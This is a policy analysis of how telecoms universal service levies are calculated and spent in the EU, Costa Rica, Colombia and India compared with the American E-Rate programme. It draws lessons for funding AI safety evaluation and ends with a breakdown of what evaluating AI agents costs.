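*Directive (EU) 2018/1972*, usually called the European Electronic Communications Code, contains the current rules. A directive sets requirements that each member state writes into its own law. Articles 84 to 92 contain the universal service obligations, which are legal duties to ensure that everyone can get a defined set of communications services at an affordable price.

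EU universal service rules guarantee consumers only two services, voice calls and adequate broadband, at a fixed location, usually their home. Each state defines "adequate", taking into account the speed most of its consumers have. The connection must at least support a list of everyday uses, including email, online banking, video calls and basic tools for online education. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) found that 21 states had adopted a definition. Most required a download speed of at least 10 megabits per second, and Romania required the most, at 100.

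Some homes are too remote for any company to serve at a profit. A member state may then designate one or more companies to meet all reasonable requests for a connection, but only if neither the market nor other public policies would provide the connection. Nine states have designated a company. According to a Commission review circulated by the Council of the European Union in January 2026, even these states imposed relatively few obligations.

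Other people can get a connection where they live but cannot afford it. If prices shut out consumers with low incomes or special social needs, the state must act. It can support those consumers directly, for example with a voucher, or require companies to offer them a cheaper tariff. This requirement normally applies to every provider. A state may limit it to designated companies only in exceptional circumstances, such as when applying it to all of them would cost too much to administer.

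Article 88 requires companies to set their terms so that customers do not have to pay for extras that are not necessary for the service they asked for.

### Equipment for users with disabilities

Article 85(4) of the directive requires states to ensure that disabled consumers receive appropriate support beyond the connection itself. Where needed, states must also take measures to make "related terminal equipment", meaning the devices customers use at the end of the line, such as telephones, available and affordable. The same provision covers specialised equipment and services that give disabled people equivalent access.

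One example is a relay service, in which an operator or interpreter relays a conversation between a person who signs or types and a person who speaks. Much of its cost is skilled labour. A deaf customer with a good video connection still needs an interpreter to phone a doctor who does not sign.

Under E-Rate, the equipment would count as the place where data ends up, and the user would have to buy it. The starting point of the EU rules is whether the person can communicate. But this wider approach applies only to disabled consumers, so it does not give low-income families a right to a computer.

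According to figures the Commission cites from a 2021 strategy, 64.3% of people with disabilities had internet access at home, compared with 87.9% of other people. Fifteen states have laws to help disabled consumers with broadband, calls or special equipment, but the Commission had too little data to judge how well these laws work.

### Calculating the net cost

A company with a universal service obligation may lose money on it. It can ask for compensation, but it cannot simply send the state a bill for everything it spent. If the national regulator thinks the obligation may be an unfair burden, it must work out the net cost, which is the amount by which the obligation leaves the company worse off. Annex VII of the European Union's directive sets out the method:

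net cost = company's net cost with the obligation − its net cost without the obligation − intangible benefits

In the formula, "net cost" means spending minus the revenue it brings in. The formula subtracts the net cost the company would have had without the obligation, because it would have served many of its customers anyway. The regulator therefore has to estimate which customers and services the company would have dropped if it had been free to choose, and count only those.

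Intangible benefits are advantages other than payments from these customers. For example, a company that serves every village may become better known and attract customers elsewhere. The regulator has to estimate what these benefits are worth and subtract that amount.

Suppose a company has three obligations in a given year. All the figures are invented:

- It serves 3,000 remote homes that it would otherwise leave without a connection. This costs €1.8 million, and each home pays €25 a month, or €900,000 in total.
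- It gives 10,000 poor customers a discount of €5 a month. They would all have paid the full price, so the company loses €600,000 of revenue.
- It spends €300,000 on relay services and equipment for disabled customers, for which it receives nothing.

| Obligation | Extra cost | Change in revenue | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote homes | €1,800,000 | +€900,000 | €900,000 |
| Discounts | €0 | −€600,000 | €600,000 |
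| Relay services and equipment | €300,000 | €0 | €300,000 |
| Total | €2,100,000 | +€300,000 | €1,800,000 |
| Less intangible benefits | | | €300,000 |
| Net cost | | | €1,500,000 |

The result depends heavily on what would have happened without the obligation. If half of the poor customers would have cancelled their contracts without the discount, the company gained what those customers paid, less the cost of serving them, rather than losing €5 a month on each. The net cost would be lower.

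The company knows more about this than the regulator does, and it gains from a high estimate. The directive therefore requires the regulator or an independent body to audit the accounts behind the calculation, and the results must be public. If the regulator chose the company through a competitive process, it may use the net cost from that process, which avoids some of the guesswork.

### When the burden is unfair, and who pays

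A company with a net cost is entitled to compensation only if the regulator also finds the burden unfair, a term the directive does not define. The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, ruled in 2010 that a burden is unfair if it is excessive for the particular company, given its equipment, finances and market share. In the example, a company with annual profits of €50 million could probably absorb €1.5 million, while one with profits of €1 million could not.

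Belgium had skipped this step. Its law treated Belgacom, the former state monopoly, as unfairly burdened by the telephone discounts it gave poor customers. The law was struck down after two rulings by the Court of Justice, according to EU Law Radar.

Once the regulator has found an unfair burden, Article 90 gives the state two ways to compensate the company, which it may combine. It can use public funds, or it can share the net cost among providers of communications networks and services. The second option is the sector levy. Suppose three companies have to contribute in proportion to their turnover, and the company with the obligation is the largest of them. A turnover of €100 million between them gives a rate of 1.5%:

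| Company | Turnover | Pays into the fund | Receives | Cost it still bears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with the obligation | €60 million | €900,000 | €1,500,000 | €900,000 |
| Second company | €30 million | €450,000 | €0 | €450,000 |
| Third company | €10 million | €150,000 | €0 | €150,000 |

If the state used public funds instead, the first company would receive the full €1.5 million and the others would pay nothing. A state that uses the levy may exempt companies below a set turnover. The regulator or a body independent of the companies that benefit must run the fund. This rule is stricter than the American arrangement, in which an association of carriers owns the fund's administrator and some carriers receive subsidies.

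The US fund sets its rate to cover its programmes' expected spending, but an EU member state can collect only the net cost of specified obligations, and only after that cost has been calculated and found to be an unfair burden. A member state's levy therefore cannot grow just because a regulator adds a programme.

### Article 92 and the services outside the obligation

Article 92 lets a state require telecoms companies to provide more than the basic set, but adds that "no compensation mechanism involving specific undertakings shall be imposed". An undertaking is, roughly, a business, so the state cannot make telecoms companies finance the additional service through a fund like the one in the example.

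Suppose the same country ordered the first company to supply 5,000 school laptops at €300 each. The bill would be €1.5 million, the same as the net cost of the company's universal service obligations. The country could make the other companies share the cost of the remote homes, the discounts and the relay services, but not the cost of the laptops, regardless of the size of the bill or the social value of the purchase.

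Article 87 of the directive lets states keep other universal services that were already in force on 20 December 2018 if national circumstances justify them, and still finance them through a levy. States were supposed to review these services by December 2021 and must do so every three years after that. A state can therefore charge companies for an older service even though a state introducing the same service today could not.

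Before the current directive, Article 32 of the 2002 Universal Service Directive contained almost the same ban, and a Belgian dispute tested it.

### The Base Company ruling

Belgium required telecoms companies to offer social tariffs, which are lower prices for groups such as people on low incomes, and extended the requirement to mobile phones and internet subscriptions. *Universal Service Excludes Mobile Service*, published by SCL, a British society for technology lawyers, explains that companies with turnover above certain thresholds had to contribute to the net cost of these tariffs. Two mobile operators, Base Company and Mobistar, objected to paying for mobile and internet discounts and took the case to Belgium's Constitutional Court, which asked the Court of Justice how to interpret the 2002 directive.

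An advocate general, who advises the Court before it rules, sided with the operators on mobile services. According to Agence Europe's *Mobile and mobile internet communications not covered by universal service*, the advocate general said Belgium could require the cheaper mobile tariffs as additional services, but would have to compensate the operators with public money rather than spread the cost among them.

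The Court gave its judgment in case C-1/14 in June 2015. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *The Universal Service Directive does not lay down a social pricing obligation* (2015), distinguishes fixed from mobile services. The 2002 directive defined universal service as a connection at a fixed location, which a mobile subscription does not need. The financing mechanism therefore applied to fixed internet subscriptions, as a summary by the consultancy Aphaia explains, but not to mobile services, including mobile internet.

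The operators won only part of their case. Belgium could still make them contribute to discounts on fixed internet connections, even if they sold mostly mobile services. It could also still require cheap mobile tariffs, but the Court ruled out one way of paying for them.

The Court was deciding which services the legislature had put inside the obligation, without weighing how useful they were. The result can look arbitrary to customers, because a poor family that relied on a mobile phone for internet access might need the discount more than a family with a fixed line.

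The law has changed since the Belgian case. The 2018 directive lets states ensure that services not provided at a fixed location, such as mobile phone service, are affordable if they consider this necessary for people to take a full part in society. Because the directive makes this part of universal service, a state could probably now share the cost of a mobile social tariff among companies. The Belgian case is still good evidence for the principle behind Article 92, but it is a poor guide to how EU law treats mobile phones today.

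Article 92 also does not stop states from taxing telecoms companies. France introduced a tax on operators' turnover in 2009, when it cut advertising on public television. The Commission challenged the tax under a different telecoms directive and lost in 2013. A state could therefore tax telecoms companies for its general budget and buy school laptops from that budget. Article 92 bans states from compensating the supplier of an additional service through a charge on particular companies.

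### A mechanism that states seldom use

Most states have provided for a sector fund in their law, but few have paid anyone. The Commission's evaluation relies partly on a study that collected data from 24 member states:

| Position in the Commission's 2026 evaluation | Number of states |
|---|---|
| Plan to use a sector fund if a burden is unfair | 17 |
| Plan to use public funding | 9 |
| Have defined how to assess an unfair burden | 8 |
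| Report having paid any compensation since 2021 | 2 |

The first two rows overlap because the Commission counts five states that would use both sources. It does not say which source the last two states used, so at most two have recently paid compensation from a sector fund.

The amounts are small as well. Where figures exist, a state's annual net cost ranges from under €1 million to about €8.6 million. Even if all 27 states had costs at the top of that range, the total would be about €232 million a year. The American fund authorised $8.6 billion in payments in 2024. The comparison is a little unfair to the EU, because its member states also subsidise networks outside the universal service rules. In 2023 they spent €5.26 billion of state aid on broadband.

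The levy could also apply to companies other than traditional telecoms providers. Austria, for example, can collect its levy from services such as messaging apps that do not use telephone numbers. Sweden does not oblige any company to provide universal service and uses a state aid scheme instead.

Several factors may explain why the funds are little used. Commercial networks, often with state aid, already reach nearly every home at the basic speeds. Only 2.1% of people in the EU could not afford an internet connection in 2024, although the share was higher among people at risk of poverty. Some states also treat affordability as a matter for the welfare system. The Commission adds that the funding process has a reputation for being bureaucratic and expensive, with a risk of litigation, particularly over sector funds.

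Even the tariffs reach only a small share of the population in most countries, and the highest share is about 2.8%. Low take-up may mean that few people need help, but the Commission also blames complicated procedures and poor publicity.

Telecoms companies want the state to pay because universal service is a public policy. National regulators generally find the present mechanism appropriate. The Commission's supporting study also favours state funding, because universal service mainly aims to correct market failures and social inequality. This argument is fair for help with poor families' bills, which resembles social security, but weaker for connecting remote homes, because every company's customers benefit from being able to call them.

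### What the Digital Networks Act would change

On 21 January 2026, the Commission proposed replacing the directive with the Digital Networks Act (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). The Act would be a regulation, so it would apply directly in every member state without national laws to implement it.

The Digital Networks Act would keep universal service but narrow it. According to Cullen International's *The DNA explained* (2026), it would cover only adequate internet access and voice calls at a fixed location, and would limit the use of the special rules for designating and financing companies. The Commission could also adopt binding rules on what counts as adequate and affordable.

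The change to financing follows the advice in WIK-Consult's supporting study, *Universal Service Obligation in electronic communications*. The study's preferred option would remove the net cost rules and the possibility of industry funding, and would require all telecoms companies to offer social tariffs wherever a state uses them. States could still compensate companies under the EU's general state aid rules.

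Those general rules would replace the calculation in Annex VII. Under the Court of Justice's 2003 *Altmark* ruling, a state that pays a company for a public service avoids the restrictions on state aid if it meets four conditions. The company's duty must be clear, the state must fix the payment formula in advance, and the payment must not exceed the cost plus a reasonable profit. The state must also either choose the company by tender or base the payment on the costs of a well-run company. The Commission's rules may still allow a payment that does not meet these conditions.

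BEREC (2026), the body of EU national telecoms regulators, objects to removing the explicit option of a sector fund. The Commission argues that states rarely use the present procedures and that the change would give them more flexibility. BEREC replies that a mechanism can be useful even when unused, because a company may voluntarily close a gap in its coverage to avoid a formal obligation and an audit of its costs.

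This is plausible but hard to test, because a fund would make few payments whether it worked as a threat or nobody needed it. BEREC's legal point is stronger. The proposal mentions financing methods in its recitals, the introductory passages that explain a law, but not in its binding articles. A state that wanted to charge its telecoms companies would therefore be less certain that it could.

The proposal would repeal Article 92 along with the rest of the directive. BEREC worries that states would lose their freedom to keep services such as electronic directories. The repeal would also end the ban on charging companies for additional services, unless the final text repeated it. Ending the ban would not necessarily lead to levies for school laptops, because the proposal moves away from sector funding in general.

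The treatment of equipment is also disputed. The proposal would secure affordable terminal equipment for consumers with disabilities, but not for people with low incomes. A recital mentions possible support for equipment and wiring inside the home, and BEREC wants such support in the articles. A family that can pay a low monthly tariff may still be unable to pay for installation, and BEREC suggests counting the cost of equipment and installation when judging whether a service is affordable.

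Disability groups also want firmer guarantees. In a joint letter in September, four organisations asked the negotiators to ensure that video and text relay services are always available (Felix, 2026, *Digital Networks Act needs to act on accessible communication*).

The Act had not become law by late October 2026. Loi (2026), in *The Digital Networks Act's Wrong Turn*, reported that Michał Kobosko, who leads the European Parliament's work on it, had written a draft report and that his committee would soon consider amendments. Parliament and the member states' governments must agree on a text, and the 2018 directive applies in the meantime.

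Kobosko's draft would also create a category for companies that account for at least 2% of the internet traffic reaching EU users at peak hours, and make dispute resolution between them and telecoms companies mandatory. Loi, writing for a project of a technology industry association, sees this as a way of forcing large online services to pay for networks. The payments would go to telecoms companies rather than a universal service fund, but the argument is similar to the American one about charging cloud providers.

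### Who pays for school computers, software and training

The EU treaties leave the organisation of schooling to member states. National, regional and local budgets therefore pay for most school technology, sometimes with EU money. Germany and Italy divide these costs in very different ways, both without a telecoms levy.

In Germany the federal states run education, and local authorities usually provide the buildings and equipment. The country changed its constitution in 2019 so that the federal government could help pay for digital equipment in schools. The resulting programme, the DigitalPakt Schule, began with €5 billion of federal money. Three additions during the pandemic brought the total to €6.5 billion, or about €600 for each of roughly 11 million pupils:

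| Part of the programme | Federal money | Main purchases |
|---|---|---|
| Original agreement, 2019 | €5 billion | Cabling, Wi-Fi, digital whiteboards, learning platforms |
| First addition, 2020 | €500 million | Laptops and tablets to lend to pupils |
| Second addition, 2020 | €500 million | IT administrators and their training |
| Third addition, 2021 | €500 million | Laptops to lend to teachers |

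The original agreement looked somewhat like E-Rate. It concentrated on infrastructure and limited what general schools could spend on laptops and tablets. Schools had to submit a plan that covered teacher training and how they would use the technology in lessons, but the agreement left that training to the federal states and did not pay for running or maintaining the equipment.

The pandemic exposed both gaps, since pupils at home needed devices and schools needed people to maintain the devices. The federal government could pay for both without deciding whether a laptop was a telecommunications service. But it had to negotiate with the 16 federal states, and the constitution limited its help to investment and temporary spending connected with that investment.

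Italy put equipment and training in the same national recovery plan, which the EU financed with money it borrowed after the pandemic. The plan allotted €2.1 billion to *Scuola 4.0*, a programme to turn 100,000 classrooms into digital learning spaces and build school laboratories. It allotted another €800 million to train about 650,000 teachers and other school staff in digital skills, or around €1,200 per person. Training made up more than a quarter of the combined budget.

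The Italian government could choose how much to spend on people and how much on equipment, whereas an American school has to find nearly all of its training money outside E-Rate. This does not prove that Italian schools used their equipment better, because training money can still be spent on poor courses.

These programmes were also temporary. The DigitalPakt's original term ended in 2024, and EU member states had to complete the work in their recovery plans by the end of August 2026. As with the laptops from the American emergency fund, replacements will need money from a new budget.

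### Where the two lines fall

The EU has no counterpart to E-Rate, which pays for what carries data to or through a school. Whether EU telecoms companies can be charged to fund a service depends instead on whether the law has made it part of a company's universal service obligation.

| Cost | E-Rate | Charge on EU telecoms companies |
|---|---|---|
| Discounted home internet for a poor family | No | Yes, if the burden is unfair |
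| Internet connection to a school | Yes, in part | Only a basic connection that would not otherwise be available |
| Wi-Fi inside a school | Yes, in part | No |
| Laptop for a pupil | No | No |
| Special equipment for a disabled consumer | No | Yes, if the burden is unfair |
| Course on teaching with technology | No | No |

The table compares one American programme with the whole EU mechanism. In the United States, Lifeline helps poor households pay their bills, and a separate charge on carriers pays for relay services.

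For AI evaluation, the EU approach would begin with the developer's legal duties. Suppose a law required AI developers to give outside examiners secure access to their models and time with their engineers. A regulator would estimate how much this cost each developer beyond the testing it would have done anyway. Staff time would count as well as software, because the test is whether the duty caused the cost. The regulator would then subtract benefits such as greater customer trust. A large developer could probably bear the remainder, so it would receive nothing, but a small one might qualify for compensation.

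The calculation would be difficult because AI developers decide for themselves how much testing to do, and a company that expected compensation might claim that it would otherwise have done very little. To check this claim, the regulator would need access to the company's accounts and perhaps its internal plans. Judging by the European funds, a regulator could also set up this whole process and then hardly use it.

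Other work, such as training new examiners or developing tests that anyone can use, would not be part of any single company's duty. A rule like Article 92 would require the public budget to cover this work, even if AI companies benefited from it. That would protect companies from having to pay for whatever else a government decided it wanted. But legislators would not have to copy this rule, and EU law already allows some charges outside telecoms, including a fee that very large online platforms pay for their own supervision.

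## National funds that do pay for devices, skills and research

Some countries use a telecoms levy to pay for things that E-Rate leaves to schools and EU law leaves to public budgets. Costa Rica's fund has bought laptops for families and pupils, Colombia's communications ministry gives schools computers and trains their teachers, and India spends part of its levy on research, including researchers' salaries. These funds have fewer restrictions on what they may buy, but several have had more trouble spending the money or getting people to use what it bought.

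### Laptops in Costa Rica

Costa Rica's National Telecommunications Fund (FONATEL) operates under the General Telecommunications Law. The *Plan Anual de Programas y Proyectos 2026*, published by the telecoms regulator SUTEL, explains that the ministry responsible for telecoms sets the goals and SUTEL designs and runs projects to meet them. SUTEL also sets the levy each year after a public hearing. The law's aims are universal access, universal service and "solidarity", which leaves room to help people use a connection as well as get one.

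The fund's first household project lowered the price of a home internet connection and a laptop, according to SUTEL's guide for recipients (2024). SUTEL's *Informe de Administración del Fondo Nacional de Telecomunicaciones* (2026) reports that by the end of 2024 the fund had subsidised internet access for 239,461 poor households and laptops for 186,558 of them. The fund had also supplied 123,643 devices and aids for disabled users to schools, clinics and community centres. It had spent about $465 million on all its programmes, including rural networks.

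Some of those devices carry software that records when they last went online. SUTEL checked 86,812 that the fund had given to the education ministry for pupils from the poorer half of the population:

| Last connection, as of December 2024 | Laptops | Tablets |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 52,463 | 3,464 |
| 2023 | 6,886 | 1,720 |
| 2022 | 18,608 | 3,452 |
| No date recorded | 159 | 60 |
| Total | 78,116 | 8,696 |

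A third of the laptops and 60% of the tablets had not gone online all year, down from 45% and 67% in August. The software would not detect a laptop that a pupil used only offline, so the true waste may be smaller. Still, this is better evidence than the FCC had about Wi-Fi on school buses.

The fund depends on other public bodies to say who needs what, and many have been slow. The national telecoms plan for 2022 to 2027 set four new targets for providing devices to children's nutrition centres, people with disabilities, a centre for inclusive education and community computer rooms. By the end of 2024, only the order for the nutrition centres had gone to tender, and a losing bidder had appealed. SUTEL blames the other three delays on the institutions that were to receive the devices. SUTEL has an interest in blaming others, but its account has some support. The welfare agency, which works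 with the fund on home internet, apologised after a paperwork error left comments on another plan unanswered for more than five months.

The same agency supplies the list of households that qualify for subsidised internet. It sent 351,674 records for the second household project, but only 212,616 were usable. SUTEL rejected one batch of 46,662 because every household in it appeared to consist only of children. SUTEL asked to suspend the project until somebody fixed the data, but the ministry refused.

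Costa Rica also has some unsettled questions about eligible costs. The fund pays for school wiring, Wi-Fi equipment and five years of internet bills. In 2022 SUTEL sent the education ministry a study of whether the fund should also pay for network security and the staff who run the network. SUTEL was still waiting for an answer at the end of 2024.

The fund's free Wi-Fi zones in parks and libraries give some idea of what happens when a subsidy for running costs ends. By December 2024, subsidies had ended at 205 of the 513 zones. Someone else was paying the running costs at 119 of those, and the other 86 had closed.

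### Computers and teachers in Colombia

Colombia's ICT ministry has a fund that collects charges from communications companies. For schools, the ministry works through Computadores para Educar, a non-profit association created in 2000. Its members are the ICT ministry, the education ministry and the national training agency (Computadores para Educar, 2025). The association began by refurbishing donated computers and later added courses for teachers.

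MinTIC's *Más colombianos con acceso y cobertura de las TIC* (2026), the ministry's account of its four years to June 2026, reports 185,012 computers and 3,665 technology laboratories for schools. Pupils could take 69,426 of the computers home. The ministry counts 2.6 million students as beneficiaries, about 14 for each new computer. It also trained more than 10,000 teachers in computational thinking, which means breaking a problem into steps a computer can follow. The equipment went to more than 9,100 school sites, so even if all of these teachers worked at those sites, there would be little more than one per site on average.

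The ministry's totals cover its whole sector, so they don't separate out what the companies' charges paid for. They also count what the ministry handed out and how many people it trained, which gives little indication of what pupils learned. The ministry does admit one weakness, that fewer people earned a certificate in its digital courses than enrolled.

In its latest call for applications, Computadores para Educar (2026) told schools it had learned over time that supplying equipment is not enough ("no basta"). Schools now apply with a teaching project, and the programme offers training and technical support along with the equipment. The previous year's call, *Formación, acompañamiento y dotación tecnológica para iniciativas escolares*, offered more than 70 billion pesos for training, equipment or both. By contrast, E-Rate provided no money for the teaching described in its old technology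 plans.

### How India's levy reaches research

India's fund dates from 2002 and originally supported basic telephone service in rural areas. Parliament extended it to mobile and broadband networks in 2006. The Telecommunications Act of 2023 then let it pay for research, pilot projects and the introduction of new telecoms products, and the government renamed it Digital Bharat Nidhi. The parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology recounts this history in its *Review of the Performance of Schemes/Projects under Digital Bharat Nidhi* (2026).

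Telecoms companies in India pay 5% of their adjusted gross revenue, which is roughly their revenue after permitted deductions. The money enters the government's general account, and the fund can spend only what Parliament appropriates. Unspent money remains earmarked for the fund in later years. Like the United States, India charges the industry, but it sends the money through the ordinary budget.

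The research programme, the Telecom Technology Development Fund, gets 5% of the levy under the Universal Service Obligation Fund's *Telecom Technology Development Fund Guidelines*. The calculation is:

research share = adjusted gross revenue × 5% × 5% = 0.25% of adjusted gross revenue

A company with ₹10 billion of such revenue pays ₹500 million, including ₹25 million for research. Chakraborty's *Manufacturing telecom gear in India may get a Rs 3,000 crore push* reported that the research share was worth about ₹5 billion a year across the industry.

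The programme opened in October 2022, before the new Act expressly allowed research. Its guidelines dealt with this by tying the work to services for rural and remote areas. Universities, research institutes, start-ups, public bodies and Indian-owned companies that do research in India can apply, alone or together. The grant can pay for:

- the salaries of scientists and technical staff
- computers, servers, test equipment and testbeds, which are controlled environments for trying out a technology
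- prototypes, field trials and fees for test laboratories
- patents, certification and work on technical standards

The fund can pay for equipment and the person who uses it, which would solve much of the problem that E-Rate creates for a school that needs a technician. It cannot pay for land or buildings.

A technical committee led by an outside expert scores each proposal and decides how much the applicant must contribute. A second committee, mostly of officials, then reviews the choice. Successful applicants usually get 15% of the grant when they sign the contract, 30% at each of two milestones and 25% at the end. They can receive the last payment even if the technology fails, provided they finish the work and submit a report and prototype. This rule would suit research on AI testing, since it is useful to know that a promising test does not work.

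The guidelines also include rules meant to keep the results available. A university must license what it develops to others at an affordable price. If it finds no licensee within two years, it must open the work to Indian companies and researchers. A company keeps its inventions, but a foreign buyer that takes over the company within two years of the project's end must pay back twice the grant.

### What the research money has bought

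By 28 February 2026 the programme had approved 136 projects worth about ₹5.43 billion. More than three years after it opened, it had therefore committed roughly one year's share of the levy. Half of the money went to 6G, the planned next generation of mobile networks:

| Field | Projects | Approved funding |
|---|---|---|
| 6G | 104 | ₹2,710 million |
| Optical communication | 3 | ₹1,740 million |
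| 5G | 11 | ₹345 million |
| Quantum communication | 5 | ₹220 million |
| Satellite communication | 4 | ₹190 million |
| Other | 9 | ₹225 million |

The parliamentary committee noticed how much had gone to advanced fields and asked for more technology that is ready to use in villages. The scoring may have encouraged the imbalance, since novelty counts for 25 of the 100 points, more than any other criterion, and no criterion is specifically about rural use.

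Construction World's *TTDF Backs 136 Telecom R&D Projects Worth Rs 5.42 Bn* lists 26 patent filings, 36 contributions to technical standards and 48 research publications. That seems a reasonable start for a programme this young, but none of these counts measures whether villages got better or cheaper connections.

A smaller scheme within the programme is closer to AI evaluation. It sets aside ₹250 million to reimburse small companies for having their telecoms equipment tested and certified. Start-ups get back 75% of the cost, very small businesses 60% and other small businesses 50%, up to ₹5 million each. If every company claimed the maximum, the money would cover 50 of them. The scheme makes testing affordable for companies that might otherwise skip it, but they are still the laboratory's customers. That matters less when a radio is tested against a published technical standard than it would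 for an AI system whose examiner has to use judgement.

The programme has also had trouble finding enough good projects. Its 2025–26 budget fell from ₹4 billion to ₹1.5 billion because evaluators shortlisted fewer proposals than expected and approved none for chipsets, according to a March 2026 report by the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. An AI evaluation fund could have the same difficulty, since a levy can raise money long before there are enough qualified examiners to spend it on.

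### The ITU's case for a broader fund

In 2021, the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms, published Msimang's argument for redesigning these funds, *Financing universal access to digital technologies and services*. Msimang (2021) writes that many of the funds began about 20 years earlier to extend telephone lines, and that their laws have not caught up. The proposed replacement, which Msimang calls "USAF 2.0" and later writers call "Fund 2.0", would still build networks but would also pay for digital skills, local content, support for small businesses, and research.

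Msimang argues that a network does little for people who cannot use it or see no reason to. Helping them costs less than building infrastructure, though the projects carry more risk. Yet about 70% of working funds were not legally allowed to spend on digital inclusion or on encouraging people to use the internet. Many did not count individual users as possible beneficiaries. In the Americas, half of the funds did not include individual mobile services in their definition of universal access.

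In Chile, for example, the telecoms fund needed a change in the law before it could subsidise poor and isolated households directly. DIPRES, the government's budget office, followed up a recommendation that the fund do this, and Congress was still considering the change when the follow-up was due in December 2025.

The Digital Regulation Platform's *Financing universal access to digital technologies and services* (2025), an update of the ITU's argument, puts more weight on working with other funders. Besides giving grants, a fund would advise governments and investors, pool money with them and invest alongside them. This could help a small levy support more work, but it would also make it harder to tell who was responsible when a project failed.

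### Money that funds collect and do not spend

Of 43 funds that gave the ITU figures in 2020, 20 had paid out half or less of what they had collected, and eight of those had paid out less than a quarter. Msimang also lists funds that backed unsuccessful projects, kept their accounts secret or faced accusations of corruption. These funds might spend no better under a broader mandate. But the law can also delay spending, because money collected for telephone lines may have to stay unspent once nobody wants more lines.

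India's levy raised ₹1.88 trillion between 2002 and November 2025, of which ₹949 billion, just over half, remained unspent. The fund had planned to spend ₹284 billion in 2025–26 but cut this to ₹96.5 billion. Most of the shortfall came from BharatNet, a programme to bring broadband to every village council. Contracts and permissions to lay cable across forests, railways and other land were late.

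BharatNet's official figures also need careful reading, because reporting only the number of "service ready" village councils would make the project look close to finished. In November 2025 the telecoms department put that number at 214,904, about 81% of the total. Three months later the parliamentary committee had a count of 78,899 working connections, which PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* puts at 30%.

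Outside checks have improved somewhat. Since July 2024, ITI, a state-owned company, has audited the mobile towers that the fund pays for and found outages, weak signals and duplicate towers. ITI is not auditing its own work, but it depends on the same fund for contracts to build parts of BharatNet, which gives it a reason to avoid embarrassing the fund.

### Whether to cut or close the funds

Telecoms operators have been the main critics of these levies. Msimang reports that operators in several countries want lower charges, or at least a justification for the current ones, and that a badly run fund becomes another tax on the sector.

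Indian operators object to the research spending in particular. *Telcos oppose the use of Digital Bharat Nidhi funds for R&D* describes a letter in which their trade association argued that the fund exists to help companies build networks where they would otherwise lose money. This is a weak legal argument, because the 2023 Act lists research as a purpose. The objection is stronger as a complaint about priorities, since most village councils still lack a working connection. But the research grants come to about 0.3% of what the levy has raised since 2002, and BharatNet's recent delays came from contracts and permits, so cancelling the research would have connected few extra villages.

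Msimang partly agrees with the critics and says some funds should close. A fund that pays out less than 60% of its money over two years should face a review, and one with serious faults in its law or management should stop collecting until somebody fixes them. But Msimang argues against abolishing the funds altogether, saying that many people still cannot get online or use a connection, and that some funds, including Pakistan's and Singapore's, have worked well.

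India's fund shows why a large balance does not settle the argument over the levy. The fund has promised ₹1.69 trillion to its projects, far more than it holds, so ending the levy now would leave a gap of about ₹744 billion. But the existing balance would last almost ten years at the rate of spending in the revised 2025–26 budget, or about four years at the ₹240 billion planned for 2026–27. The operators would have a good case for a lower rate if the delays continued, but not if the fund started to spend what it budgets.

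### Why these funds could buy more than E-Rate

The wording of the law explains part of the difference. India's Act lists research and pilot projects, so nobody has to argue that research spending, such as a scientist's salary, counts as a "service" to a village. E-Rate's supporters have had to make similar arguments about hotspots.

Costa Rica's fund bought devices for schools outright, and India pays researchers a first instalment before they start. Outright purchase reaches schools that could not afford their share of an E-Rate bill, but it removes a useful check, because a school that has to pay even 10% of the price has some reason to refuse tablets it will not use. India keeps part of that check by requiring applicants to contribute.

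These funds also work with ministries that have responsibilities beyond telecoms. Colombia's education ministry, for example, belongs to the association that delivers the computers, whereas the FCC has no authority over how American schools train teachers. Partnership helps only if the partner does its share, as Costa Rica found with its household lists. A fund for AI evaluation would run the same risk if it relied on a health ministry to choose which medical systems to test.

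Msimang suggests that a country might keep its traditional fund for networks and create a separate one for research and small businesses, because the two need different skills to run. Separate funds would also stop a large construction programme from crowding out research, or research from taking money meant for rural service. The equivalent for AI would be separate budgets for examining particular systems and for inventing better tests.

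## What AI safety evaluation costs and who pays now

A fund built like E-Rate would pay for an AI examiner's software and computing time, but not for most of the examiner's salary. The share left unpaid depends on the type of work. People probably cost more than computing in an audit or a short evaluation, but computing can cost more when examiners repeat long tests or check a system every day. Developers, governments and philanthropists pay for this work now, and developers largely decide which outsiders get access to their systems.

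### The parts of the bill

Much current testing concerns AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in many steps, for example by writing a program, running it and fixing the errors. Before testing one, somebody has to devise the tasks and build a test environment, a closed-off computer system where the agent can work without doing damage. Experts may attempt the same tasks to provide a human baseline, which gives the agent's score some meaning. Audits and monitoring share some of these costs and add others:

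| Cost | Evaluation | Audit | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Designing tests and checking results | Interviewing employees and reviewing records | Investigating alerts |
| Outside experts | Human baselines and grading | Advice on security or a specialist field | Occasional reviews |
| Software and test environment | Tasks and a safe place to run them | Little, unless the audit includes tests | Systems that record activity and raise alerts |
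| Model usage and computing | Every run of every test | Little, unless the audit includes tests | Every check, for as long as the system is in use |
| Secure access | A connection to an unreleased model | Protected rooms, background checks and legal agreements | Continuing access to records |
| Reporting | One set of results | Findings, the company's reply and a public summary | Regular updates |

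When researchers release a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks), they often publish what they spent on model usage and computing. The other costs are harder to find. Outside evaluators nearly always work under confidential contracts negotiated with one developer at a time, and Brundage and colleagues note that regulators and the public rarely see the terms. This confidentiality probably also hides the price of secure access and reporting.

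### Staff and expert time

Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialist non-profits and government institutes probably had only a few hundred full-time employees assessing the most capable AI systems in January 2026. METR, a non-profit that tests how well agents carry out long tasks, had roughly 21 to 50 staff. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had 15 to 20.

These headcounts allow only a rough comparison of costs. If an employee costs $300,000 a year with overheads, METR's staff would cost between $6.3 million and $15 million a year. The Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a Princeton project that ranks AI agents, spent about $40,000 on one large round of tests, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the AI model-sharing site Hugging Face. At that rate, $40,000 would pay for one employee for about seven weeks.

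The $40,000 also leaves out the work that made the tests usable. HAL's team wrote software to spread the runs across hundreds of virtual machines, which cut the time from weeks to hours. Somebody then had to check the tests themselves for mistakes, since even thousands of runs of a faulty test reveal little. An agent that did nothing passed 38% of one set of airline customer-service tasks. HAL also had to remove one agent configuration after finding leaked data in it.

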